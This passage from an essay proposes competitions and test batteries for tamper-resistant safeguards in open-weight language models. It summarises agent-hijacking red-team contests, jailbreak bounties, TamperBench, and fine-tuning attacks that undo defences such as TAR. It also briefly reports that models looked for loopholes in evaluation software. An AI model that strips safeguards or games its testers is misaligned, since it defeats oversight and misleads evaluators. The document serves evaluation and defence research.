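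Even the performance gap depended on how one measured it. On a Pentium processor, Biham found that Rijndael took 1,276 cycles to encrypt a block and Serpent took 1,800. When he cut both to their minimum rounds, Serpent was slightly faster, at 956 cycles against 1,021. Better programmers later got the full Rijndael down to 320 cycles and the full Serpent to 800, which restored Rijndael's lead in software. In hardware, Serpent looked like the most efficient entry for at least one common use. NIST also declined to list the speeds of the fastest Serpent programs because a computer had needed about 1,000 hours of searching to produce them, though that is very little effort for a cipher that billions of devices might use.

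Designers learn from results like this. Bernstein submitted Salsa20 to eSTREAM with 20 rounds. He initially offered no shorter version because he expected people to read a choice between 12 and 20 rounds as a lack of confidence in 12. After what had happened to Serpent, he didn't dare to propose more than 20. The committee still selected a 12-round version. Bernstein argues that thin margins even benefit academic cryptographers, because a steady supply of broken ciphers lets them keep writing papers. He thinks most breaks would never happen if a competition required twice as many rounds as seemed necessary.

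For a language model, usefulness would take the place of speed. If a committee sets a minimum level of resistance and then picks the most useful model that reaches it, entrants will do just enough to pass, and a modest improvement in attacks will defeat the winner. One could define a model's margin as the cost of the cheapest known successful attack divided by the attack budget that the developer claims the model can resist. If a developer claims resistance to a $420 attack and the cheapest known successful attack costs $4,200, the margin is tenfold. The organisers could require a tenfold margin from every entrant, but model developers can't increase their margin as easily as cipher designers can add rounds.

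### How likely is a breakable winner?

Bernstein turns these worries into a simple model. Let p(M) be the probability that somebody publishes a break of a new proposal within M months, and p(∞) the probability that somebody ever does. Now suppose that a committee waits 36 months and picks a winner at random from the unbroken entries. The probability that the winner is breakable is

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36))

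The fraction is the share of proposals that survive 36 months but are broken later, divided by the total share that survive 36 months.

Bernstein illustrates this with invented numbers. Out of 1,000 proposals, cryptanalysts break 100 within 36 months, so p(36) is 0.1. They break another 10 between month 36 and month 180, so p(∞) is at least 0.11. The probability that the winner is breakable is then at least 0.01 / 0.9, or about 1.1%, which matches the 10 weak proposals among the 900 survivors. The true figure could be higher, because cryptanalysts may break more of the survivors after month 180. He asks whether cryptographers should worry about a 2^-64 chance of picking a weak key while they ignore a chance above 1% of picking a weak cipher.

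Real committees don't choose at random, and if they always take the fastest unbroken entry, the winner will almost certainly be a fast design. If ten fast entries each have an even chance of being broken within 36 months, all ten will be broken in only about one competition in a thousand. Users then bear the risks of fast designs, even if slower ones are safer. Bernstein concedes that the data might show the reverse, and that nobody has collected enough of it. The AES entries suggest that p(12) is about one third, but 15 ciphers are a tiny sample.

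Nobody could make this estimate for tamper-resistance defences yet. An attacker with an unlimited budget can undo any known safeguard, so p(∞) would simply be 1. The probability means something only for a fixed budget and a fixed definition of success, and few published defences specify both. TAR and RepNoise date from 2024, so even they won't have been public for 36 months until 2027. A usable dataset would need the following for each defence:

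- the date of publication and the exact claim, including the attacker's budget and the usefulness condition
- the date and cost of the first successful attack within that budget
- the attempts that failed, with the hours and computing that went into them
- the type of defence, such as refusal training, unlearning or data filtering

Failed attempts to break a defence matter most, and researchers rarely publish them. Without them, readers can't distinguish a defence that nobody has attacked from one that ten good teams have failed to break. The type of defence matters because Bernstein's model treats breaks as independent, whereas a new attack on one unlearning method may well defeat several others. Eight similar defences therefore don't provide eight separate pieces of evidence.

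Suppose designers publish 40 defences, and attackers break 30 of them in the first year and two more in the second. A competition that picked at random from the ten survivors after one year would have at least a 20% chance of picking a breakable one. Survivors can still be a risky choice when most entries fall quickly, because even a few later breaks may be a large share of the defences left.

### What to select

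A cryptographic competition selects an algorithm, and the nearest equivalent in AI is a training method. The organisers could apply each team's method to the same model and compare the results, and any developer could later use the winner. But unlike a cipher, a training method may give different results on a larger model, on different data or with different settings. Timing attacks on AES showed how a sound algorithm can become insecure when programmers implement it, and a training method leaves much more for the developer to decide.

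Teams could enter finished models instead. Attackers would then have a definite target, and the result would hold for that exact file. It might not hold for the developer's next model, though. Developers now release new models every few months, so a competition that took 28 months, as AES did, would span several generations. A rich company could also win because it had a better model to begin with.

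The third option is to select a test. Teams would submit attacks and ways of measuring harm, and the winner would be the submission that exposed the most weaknesses in defences its team had never seen. This would help evaluators immediately, but it wouldn't give developers a defence to put in their models.

The best choice is probably a training method, with safeguards against overfitting. Teams would submit their code, and the organisers would run it on several models that the teams had not seen, then publish the weights for anyone to attack. This is affordable for methods that modify a finished model. Data filtering costs far more, because the organisers must pretrain a model from scratch. For 7 billion weights and a trillion tokens, at the prices assumed earlier:

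6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 4.2 × 10^22 operations, or about $87,500

Ten such entries, each on one model, would cost nearly $900,000. The organisers would need a sponsor, or would have to use smaller models and accept some doubt about whether the results apply to larger ones.

### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, by Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, describes a competition Amazon ran between AI attackers and defenders. In 2025 the company funded ten university teams. Five built automated attackers, and five built safe coding assistants from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which Amazon had trained for the purpose. An attacker won a conversation if the assistant produced Python code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack.

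The competition had three tournaments and a final. Each tournament consisted of 5,000 conversations of up to five prompts, with 200 conversations between each attacker and each defender. A program looked for flawed code, and three cybersecurity experts judged the remaining conversations by majority vote. So that the experts didn't have to study every line, Amazon counted any code an assistant wrote in response to a malicious request as a success for the attacker, even if the code was harmless.

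Amazon also wanted to stop defenders from winning by refusing everything, so it tested how much of the original model's usefulness each assistant kept. It then multiplied the share of attacks the assistant resisted by the fourth power of that fraction. An assistant that kept 90% of its usefulness lost about a third of its score. In the first tournament, one team resisted 87% of attacks but kept only 75% of the model's usefulness, and scored 27 out of 100. Another resisted only 50% but lost no usefulness, and scored 50. TAR kept only about 15% of its conversation score in the tests by Che and colleagues. With usefulness measured by that score alone, TAR would have scored less than 0.1 out of 100 even if it had resisted every attack.

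The defenders' average score rose from 48 in the first tournament to 60 in the second and 69 in the third, mostly because they restored the assistants' usefulness. Sahai and colleagues conclude that the assistants became consistently safer, but in their tables the average share of attacks resisted fell from 69% to 67% before rising to 73%. The attackers were also improving, so even a steady rate was something of an achievement.

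The third tournament also shows how much the ranking depends on the scoring rule:

| Defender's rank | Amazon's score | Attacks that succeeded, average of five attackers | Attacks that succeeded, strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.1 | 14.6% | 44.5% |
| 2 | 81.3 | 17.1% | 65.5% |
| 3 | 72.3 | 25.0% | 38.5% |
| 4 | 70.5 | 26.3% | 61.5% |
| 5 | 40.6 | 50.8% | 83.5% |

The second-placed assistant stopped nearly everything that three of the attackers tried, but lost almost two thirds of its conversations with the best attacker. If Amazon had ranked the defenders by their worst match-up, the third team would have come first and the second team fourth. Ranking by average may be reasonable for a service with all sorts of users, but it would be wrong for open weights, because the strongest attacker can publish the altered model and everyone else can download it.

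In the final, eight expert judges attacked the assistants by hand and reviewed the automated attacks for novelty. Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* names PurpCorn-PLAN, from the University of Illinois, as the winning defender and PurCL, from Purdue University, as the winning attacker. The company scheduled a second edition for February to September 2026.

Amazon's competition didn't measure tamper resistance, because the attackers never had the weights. Amazon built its own model partly so that attackers couldn't identify it and study a copy. A tampering competition would have to publish everything, but several of Amazon's lessons still apply. Attackers complained that they learned too little about each opponent from 200 conversations, so Amazon added an unscored round of the same length in which they could probe for weaknesses. Rankings also changed sharply between tournaments,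 which Sahai and colleagues attribute to defenders training on the attacks that had just beaten them. Attackers therefore had a reason to hold back their best methods, since using them in one tournament would help defenders prepare for the next. The organisers of a tampering competition could freeze the entries before the last round of attacks and score an attack whenever it arrives.

### Whether to start now

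The obvious objection to a competition is that no defence yet deserves to win. Even the best ones last only several hundred steps against outsiders, and TAR badly damages the model. Developers would still cite the official status of the winner, even if it was only the least bad entry, and regulators might write that defence into rules. Bernstein describes a similar problem in cryptography, where he says official denials of DES's weaknesses delayed stronger ciphers for decades.

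Waiting for a good defence, however, assumes that people would recognise one. As long as designers set their own tests, a real advance could look much like an inflated claim. Even if it found no winner, a competition would force designers to state comparable claims and give capable attackers a reason to spend months on other people's defences. It would also begin to produce the data that Bernstein's estimate requires.

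The case for starting now is stronger, provided the organisers are free to choose no winner. Cryptography offers precedents. The US government's first call for an encryption standard, in 1973, drew a disappointing response, so officials had to issue another. NIST took four candidates into the fourth post-quantum round and selected only one. For tamper resistance, the call could set minimum requirements in advance. For example, undoing a safeguard must take at least half the resources needed to teach the same knowledge to a similar model that never had it, and the safeguard must reduce the model's usefulness by no more than 5%. If every entry fell short, the organisers would publish the attacks and the resources each required, name no winner and open another round a year later.

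## Inviting the public to attack

Most attackers in a cryptographic competition are specialists, and many have entries of their own. A public attack period lets anyone try to break a system for a fixed time under published rules, usually for money. Companies like the format because it works for a single finished product and doesn't need rival entries.

An organiser has to decide what access attackers get, how long they have, what they can win, who may enter, what counts as a break and whether attackers may publish what they find. One bad decision can make the outcome meaningless. The organisers of three well-known contests chose as follows.

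| | DES key search, 1997–99 | SDMI music watermarks, 2000 | Swiss Post e-voting, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The full algorithm, an encrypted message and its first few words | Sample recordings and a remote checking service, but no description of the technology | A running test system, with the source code under separate terms |
| Duration | Until somebody found the key | About three weeks | Four weeks |
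| Prize | $10,000, with less for slow solutions in later rounds | Up to $10,000 for each technology | Up to 50,000 francs for a flaw and 150,000 in total |
| Eligibility | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone who registered and accepted the rules |
| What counts as a break | The correct key | A recording that still sounds good but no longer shows the mark | Changing votes, learning how somebody voted or getting into the system |
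| Right to publish | Unrestricted | Prize winners had to keep their methods secret | For flaws in the source code, only after telling Swiss Post and waiting |

### Hunting for a DES key

DES has a 56-bit key, so an attacker has to try at most 2^56 keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16. Critics had complained since the 1970s that this was too few. In January 1997, RSA Data Security, which sold encryption software, offered $10,000 to the first person to find the key to a particular message. A volunteer project called DESCHALL won in June by spreading the search over thousands of ordinary computers on the internet.

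RSA then repeated the contest and paid the full prize only for a much faster solution. In early 1998 another volunteer network, distributed.net, took 39 days to find the key. That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. In January 1999 the machine and the network worked together and found a key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. At their top speed of 245 billion keys a second, they could have tried every possible key in about three and a half days.

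The contests were useful because they showed when an attack that everyone already knew was possible in principle could be carried out, and how much it would cost. They taught nobody anything new about the cipher's mathematics. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998), in *Essays*, wrote that a 56-bit key had been long enough in the mid-1970s but could now be pitifully small. A contest on tamper resistance could likewise show how much money an attacker needs to undo a given safeguard.

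### Watermarks and lawyers

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a group of record labels and electronics companies that planned to hide inaudible marks in recordings so that music players could refuse illicit copies. In September 2000, it invited the public to remove the marks. For each of four watermarking technologies, attackers received one piece of music with and without the mark, then had to remove the mark from a second piece, which they received only in marked form. SDMI didn't explain how the marks worked. Attackers could check a result only by sending it to SDMI's server, whereas a pirate with a music player could have run as many checks as they liked at home.

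A team led by Edward Felten of Princeton University reported that it had defeated all four watermarks within the three weeks. SDMI disputed this. Winners had to promise confidentiality, so the team had given up any claim to the prize, and it planned to present its methods at a workshop in April 2001. The Recording Industry Association of America then warned Felten in a letter that publication could expose the researchers to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law against tools for getting around copy protection.

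The researchers withdrew the paper, although a copy leaked online, and in June they sued for the right to publish it. The industry replied that it had never intended to sue them. The researchers presented the work in August, ten months after the contest had closed, and a judge dismissed their lawsuit in November.

SDMI's secrecy clause would have let SDMI control what the public heard about a break. Felten's team could speak only because it had turned down the prize money. If every successful attacker has to stay silent, outsiders can't tell a system that survived from one whose makers paid attackers not to disclose a break.

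### A voting system and its proofs

In 2019 Swiss Post ran a public test of an online voting system that the Spanish company Scytl had developed. More than 3,000 people registered, and they sent in 173 reports. Swiss Post confirmed 16 of them, all minor, so the system did well if judged by the contest alone.

Meanwhile three researchers, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, were reading a copy of the source code that had leaked online, so they had never agreed to Swiss Post's conditions. The system protected the secrecy of the vote by having several servers shuffle the encrypted ballots, and each server had to give a mathematical proof that it had changed none of them. The proof relied on numbers that the server generated. A dishonest server could generate them in a way that left it with a secret, which it could use to swap some votes and still produce a proof that passed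 every check.

The researchers published this flaw on 12 March, halfway through the test. On 25 March, the day after the test ended, they published another, which let a dishonest server turn valid votes into nonsense during decryption without being detected. Swiss Post withdrew the system from the national vote in May.

Thousands of participants probably missed these flaws because the intrusion test encouraged them to break in from outside, while the proofs were meant to catch someone already inside. Finding the flaws also took rare expertise and a lot of reading. Swiss Post now publishes the code under much more open terms and has run a permanent bounty programme since 2021, with rewards of up to 250,000 francs.

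### Why survival proves little

Schneier (1998) argued in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that an unclaimed prize for breaking a product does not prove the product is secure, though companies often reason that it does. He said contests are generally unfair because organisers tend to withhold things that a real attacker would know. Nobody controls the analysis either, so the organiser can't tell how much expert effort went into it. He also thought prizes were rarely good incentives, because expert analysis is worth far more than most companies offer.

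The invented security target from earlier illustrates the point about prizes. It allowed two engineers a total of 80 hours of work and $420 of computing. If they value their time at $200 an hour, an attempt costs them $16,420. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, they would need a prize of about $164,000 to break even on average. Some people attack for fun or reputation, but an organiser who relies on them has little influence over what they attack.

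A 1998 reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list added that a successful attacker may not tell anyone. Someone who breaks a product during the contest can wait until it ships and then earn much more than the prize. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, because a criminal who finds an easy way to strip the safeguards has a strong reason to keep quiet until the developer releases the weights.

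Even so, contests expose weak systems. The searches for DES keys embarrassed officials who had defended the short key, and SDMI learned within weeks that capable people could attack its watermarks. A repeatable break is good evidence no matter who found it or why. An organiser who wants to cite a system's survival as evidence has to record who tried to break it, for how long and with which methods, and few contests have done that.

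### Paying for jailbreaks

AI companies have enthusiastically adopted public contests, mostly to test what people can do with prompts. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes one of the larger ones. Red-teaming means attacking a system to test it. The security company Gray Swan hosted the contest, then analysed the data with CAISI, the UK's AISI and several AI developers. Attackers tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents might read. Agents are models that can use tools such as e-mail or a web browser.

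More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models weren't consistently safer. Reporting only whether anyone had succeeded would have hidden these differences, so a contest with many attackers is more useful if it measures how often each system breaks or how much effort it takes to break.

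Anthropic has tested the same kind of defence in private and in public. In 2024 it invited outsiders to attack a model guarded by classifiers, which are smaller models that screen prompts and answers. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions. An estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none found one. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week, and 339 people held about 300,000 conversations with it. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

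The two results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier version refused many harmless requests, which made it easier to defend. Still, they show that 3,000 hours of attacks without a break offer little reassurance. Anthropic estimated that attackers spent about 3,700 hours on the public test, so it paid them about $15 an hour on average, much less than a security consultant would charge.

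OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about dangerous biology. Researchers had to apply, and those accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. Anthropic raised its top reward to $25,000 that year, also for invited researchers. Companies have good reasons not to publish a working method for extracting bioweapons advice, but outsiders then depend on the company to report the result, as they would have with SDMI.

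None of these contests measured tamper resistance, since the attackers never had the weights. OpenAI came closer in August 2025, when it offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models. Entrants could run the model on their own machines. But they had to find bad behaviour, such as deception, in the model as OpenAI had released it, and the challenge didn't rank them by how cheaply they could retrain it.

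Attackers in a public tampering contest need the model's weights, but the organiser can't recall a dangerous model if its safeguards fail. One solution is to test the method on a harmless subject, for example by removing a model's knowledge of medieval law and paying people to restore it. Everybody could then have full access and publish everything, though the result might not apply exactly to biology. To test the finished product before release, the developer could let a smaller group of attackers retrain it on the developer's servers. This keeps the weights private, but the developer can see what the attackers are doing and may restrict their methods.

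### What 300 failures prove

Suppose that nobody breaks the safeguard and the organiser has counted the attempts. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n. The organiser can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. The limit is the p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

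Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 failures, the success rate is therefore unlikely to exceed about 1%.

Even at a rate of 1%, somebody who has the weights and makes another 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding. To show that an attacker who tries k times has at most a 5% chance, the testers need about 58 × k failures, so 300 failures would cover only an attacker who tries five times. If each attempt takes 80 hours, 300 attempts take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person.

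Attempts in real contests also aren't independent, because people read the same papers and copy what worked for others. CAISI reports families of universal attacks that often worked across scenarios and models, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. Three hundred failed attempts that use only ten different methods may be little more informative than ten failed attempts, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate of 26%.

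Skill is just as uneven. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest with 11 challenges that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of 217 active teams, 98% solved the introductory challenge and 34% solved the final one. All but one of the 74 teams that solved the final challenge solved at least ten challenges in total. This is partly because the final challenge counts towards the ten. But 46 teams with fewer than ten solutions also tried the final challenge, and only one of them solved it.

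If 15 of 300 attempts come from experts and the rest from people with no real chance, the bound of 1% still holds for the average entrant. For the experts, 15 failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 18%. A developer who worries about capable attackers needs the figure for experts, and can calculate it only with a record of who made each attempt. The bound also gets worse if attackers withhold their successes. If only half of them would report a break, the limit doubles to 6/n, and if none would, the contest provides no evidence of resistance.

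So 3/n is best read as the strongest claim a clean result could support, and most real contests support much less. It is still useful for exposing exaggeration. A company that cites 50 failed attempts as proof of security can't exclude a success rate of 6%, even if the contest was ideal.

### When the attackers are models

AI is starting to do some of the attacking work that Bernstein found scarce. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five AI models could break 191 cryptographic schemes, nearly all of them entries in past NIST competitions. The models received the source code and had to write a program that carried out the attack. The testers then ran the program against fresh secrets, so nobody had to judge whether a plausible argument was right.

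People had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, broke 32 of these, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 broke 42. The models may have remembered some of the published attacks, so their results on the other 142 schemes are more interesting. For nearly all of these, Fluri and colleagues had found no published practical attack. Together, the five models broke 14 of them at full strength. Ten of those breaks exploited mistakes in the submitted software, two exploited gaps in the specification, and two exploited flaws in the design.

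One of the two flaws was in SpoC, an entry in a competition for ciphers that suit small devices. SpoC skips a scrambling step when the message is empty, and two models independently found a way to use this to recover the entire key with two requests. The other flaw was in KINDI, a post-quantum scheme whose designers had left out a computationally demanding check because of a proof that it was unnecessary. Mythos 5 found an attack that showed the proof was wrong. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before.

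A further test makes it less likely that the models were only repeating their training data. In May 2026, after that data ended, researchers published an attack on the core function of AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, for cases where somebody uses the same secret with many public settings. Four of six models still found a working attack on at least one version of the problem, although none rediscovered the stronger of the two published methods.

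No model broke SIKE, the post-quantum entry that researchers had broken in 2022, so a contest with only these models as attackers would have missed its flaw. On the schemes with known breaks, the models usually identified the right weakness but ran out of time before they had working code. More time or a newer model might well change the result, so an organiser should record which model failed and how long it had.

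Machine-learning defences may be harder for AI agents to attack than ciphers, if only because their code is messy. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on defences meant to keep image classifiers accurate when somebody makes tiny changes to a picture. One agent broke 75% of 24 tidy versions written for teaching, but only 13% of 51 real defences. The best agent on the real defences broke 21%. These results are from March 2025, and models have improved much since. The researchers' trouble with the code may be the more lasting finding. They selected 211 papers with published code and could get the defences from only 46 to run. Organisers of a tampering contest should refuse any entry that doesn't run on a clean machine.

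Cheap AI labour also makes the 3/n bound easier to abuse. A developer can run the same model 300 times over a weekend, report no successes and claim a success rate below 1%. But the runs share the model's knowledge and blind spots, so they are closer to one contestant making a long attempt than to 300 separate contestants. Using several different models alongside human teams would be better, and so would counting the different methods tried as well as the runs. The organiser must also check every claimed success on fresh material, because models may look for loopholes in the test software. In *CryptanalysisBench*, most models spent their remaining time doing this after judging a full-strength scheme to be secure.

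### How much to publish

Cryptographers normally publish attacks so that others can check them and stop using weak designs. Attacks found by AI strained this custom in late 2026. On 30 November Anthropic published its theoretical attack on lattices. Five days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government but would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

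The government apparently wanted more than discretion. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times story that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, adds that Google paused as well. Its anonymous sources say that the NSA is considering security clearances for researchers and wants to see significant findings first. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

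Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objected. She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems that people use, but she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided with the government on who should decide, and said on a podcast that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue".

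Secrecy also made rumours hard for outsiders to refute. Before the companies said anything, people online were claiming that Anthropic had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, describes many of the rumours as unfounded.

In cryptography, it seems reasonable to announce a weakness but withhold the method for a time, because users can use the delay to protect themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027. Nobody can repair a released open-weight model, so a delay protects users much less. Developers about to release another model with the same safeguard most need to know about the weakness, and they can act on the announcement without knowing the method.

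An organiser could therefore immediately publish the type of attack, the resources it required and its result, and give the full method to the developer and independent evaluators. The rules should set a date in advance after which attackers may publish the full method, unless an independent body finds that publication would make serious harm much easier. The developer shouldn't make that decision, because it could block publication of a successful attack, as SDMI tried to do.

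Access to the best AI attackers may become a harder problem than publication. Fluri and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, because the models' safeguards blocked the work, and they could use Mythos 5 only because some of them collaborated with Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI are now adding more safeguards against cryptographic attacks. If developers restrict research on tampering in the same way, outsiders will have to test open-weight models with weaker tools than the developers have. A contest could avoid this if the developers gave approved entrants access to their strongest models and let them report any failure.

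## Building a fixed set of tests that attackers cannot outgrow

Once evaluators build a standard set of tests from the attacks that succeed in contests, developers no longer choose their own tests. But developers can study the set and build safeguards that do well on it and badly against other attacks.

### Checking the specification and breaking the product

Conformance testing checks whether a product does what its specification requires, and attack testing checks whether somebody can break it. Conformance tests are cheaper. They are also easier to repeat, because two competent laboratories should get the same result, whereas the result of an attack test depends on the attacker's skill, time and luck.

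FIPS 140 relies mainly on conformance tests. The US government has used this standard since 1994 to validate cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts data. An accredited laboratory tests each module, then NIST and its Canadian partner agency review the report and issue the certificate. Federal agencies that protect sensitive data with cryptography must use validated modules, so vendors have a strong reason to apply. The standard has four levels.

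| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms that work correctly, with no special physical protection |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show whether somebody has opened the device, and separate logins for users and administrators |
| 3 | Circuits that erase the keys when somebody opens the device, and logins for individual people |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

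The levels mostly describe how well a device resists attempts to open it. Laboratories test the algorithms the same way at every level. In a known-answer test, the laboratory gives keys and messages to the module and compares the output with the correct ciphertexts. Another test feeds the output back into the algorithm thousands of times, which exposes rare errors. These tests catch programming mistakes, which are common, but a program that computes AES correctly and leaks the key through its timing will pass them all. FIPS 140-2, the 2001 version, listed timing attacks among those it had no testable requirements for.

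In January 2010 the German security company SySS reported that it could open encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The drives had Level 2 certificates and used AES with a 256-bit key, and SySS found nothing wrong with the encryption. A program on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive a command to unlock. That command was always the same, whatever the password, so an attacker could send it without knowing the password. Kingston recalled its drives and the other two companies issued updates. NIST replied that the fault appeared to be in the software that authorised decryption, outside the module it had certified. That was probably true, but an attacker with a lost drive could still read the data on it.

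The tests missed a flaw called DUHK, short for "Don't Use Hard-coded Keys", for a different reason. Many validated products generated random numbers with an algorithm that needed a secret key. Cryptographers had known since 1998 that anyone who learned this key could work out the generator's internal state and predict its output. In 2017 Shaanan Cohney, Matthew Green and Nadia Heninger read the public certification documents of hundreds of products and found twelve whose vendors had built a fixed key into the software. They showed that they could decrypt traffic protected by an old version of Fortinet's firewall software. A known-answer test can't detect this flaw, because the tester supplies the key and the generator then produces the right numbers.

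A language model can also pass a conformance test and still be easy to tamper with. In such a test, an evaluator can check that the file has the right fingerprint, that the model refuses a standard list of harmful requests, and that it remains useful. Ordinary refusal training is enough to pass these checks, but a short fine-tuning run can undo it, so the test battery has to consist mainly of attacks.

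### TamperBench

TamperBench, from Hossain and colleagues, is the closest thing to such a set of tests. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences. Two of the attacks fine-tune a model on harmless data, to see whether ordinary customisation weakens its safeguards. Six fine-tune it on harmful data in different ways, and one disturbs its activations without changing the weights. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and used earlier results to choose later combinations, for a total of 360 runs per model.

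An automated judge, StrongREJECT, scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers kept the highest score from runs in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the version of the model Qwen3-8B with the highest StrongREJECT score answered only 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, down from 59%.

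Every model exceeded 0.74 in the worst case, including the five with added defences. The Llama model reached 0.87 with the CRL defence and 0.88 without it. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the model with this defence scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Larger size didn't help either. In a smaller trial, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 under one type of attack, while the 8-billion version had reached 0.83.

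A battery should report a model's scores both before and after tampering, because tampering may not account for most of a high final score. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90 after tampering, but it had started at 0.64.

Searching over an attack's settings can change the verdict on a safeguard, because an attacker needs only one setting that works. Suppose 5% of the possible settings defeat a defence. A tester who tries one at random will conclude 95% of the time that the defence holds. A tester who tries 40 at random has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of finding one that breaks it, and a program that learns from its failures should do better. So a designer and an outsider can use the same type of attack, report their results honestly and still reach opposite conclusions. Extra trials can make a model's worst result worse but never better, so evaluators should also give every model the same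 number of trials.

TamperBench leaves out several things that a standard would need. The published results cover only refusals, so they don't apply to models that never learned the dangerous material. They show how harmful a model became but not the cheapest way to make it that harmful. The search also costs money. The invented security target from earlier allowed $420 for all runs, including failures, which would leave about $1.17 for each of the 360 runs.

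The nine attacks also leave out those that involve no training and so take less computing power. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two such attacks on TAR and SEAM, which were both built to stop fine-tuning. SEAM is meant to ruin the model when somebody fine-tunes it for harm. Success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

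### What happened to TAR

When Tamirisa and colleagues first presented TAR in August 2024, they claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and that they had tested it against 28 attackers. Qi and colleagues published their re-evaluation about four months later. As they had with RepNoise, they reran the original attacks, this time running three of them five times each with different random seeds. TAR's designers had reported biology test scores near 25%, the level expected from guessing, for two of these attacks and about 45% for the third. In the reruns, the best of the five scores exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the undefended model's 70%. The original figures were within the range of the new results, so the designers had probably reported real runs that happened to go well for the defence.

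Qi and colleagues then looked at how TAR worked and found that it made fine-tuning unstable in the first few steps, which often damaged the model before it could learn anything. They designed a version of the attack that kept the early steps stable, and it succeeded consistently. This is an adaptive attack, meaning that the attacker designs it with knowledge of the particular defence. Che and colleagues, who tried a range of standard attacks, had reached at most 36% against TAR, although they may have tested a different version of it.

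The biology test had also made the model appear to have forgotten more than it had. The first released version of TAR seemed to guess at random, but it scored above 45% when the testers put the questions in the usual chat format and read its full answers. A second version fixed that but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Even then, the testers could largely restore the hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning the model on text whose content the designers had meant it to keep. That text shouldn't have taught it anything it had lost, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

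The designers had reported TAR's average result across the 28 attackers. Twenty of these fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and both largely broke the defence. Those two had a combined weight of 7% in the simple average.

In a later version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps and report results for 26 attackers. They acknowledge that TAR is weaker against LoRA-style methods and some unfamiliar learning rates, and that it lowers the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The headline figure, a biology score of 35.2% after attack, is still an average. It would have been the same if two attacks had restored the full 70.5% and the other 24 had reached only about 32%.

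### Models that never learned

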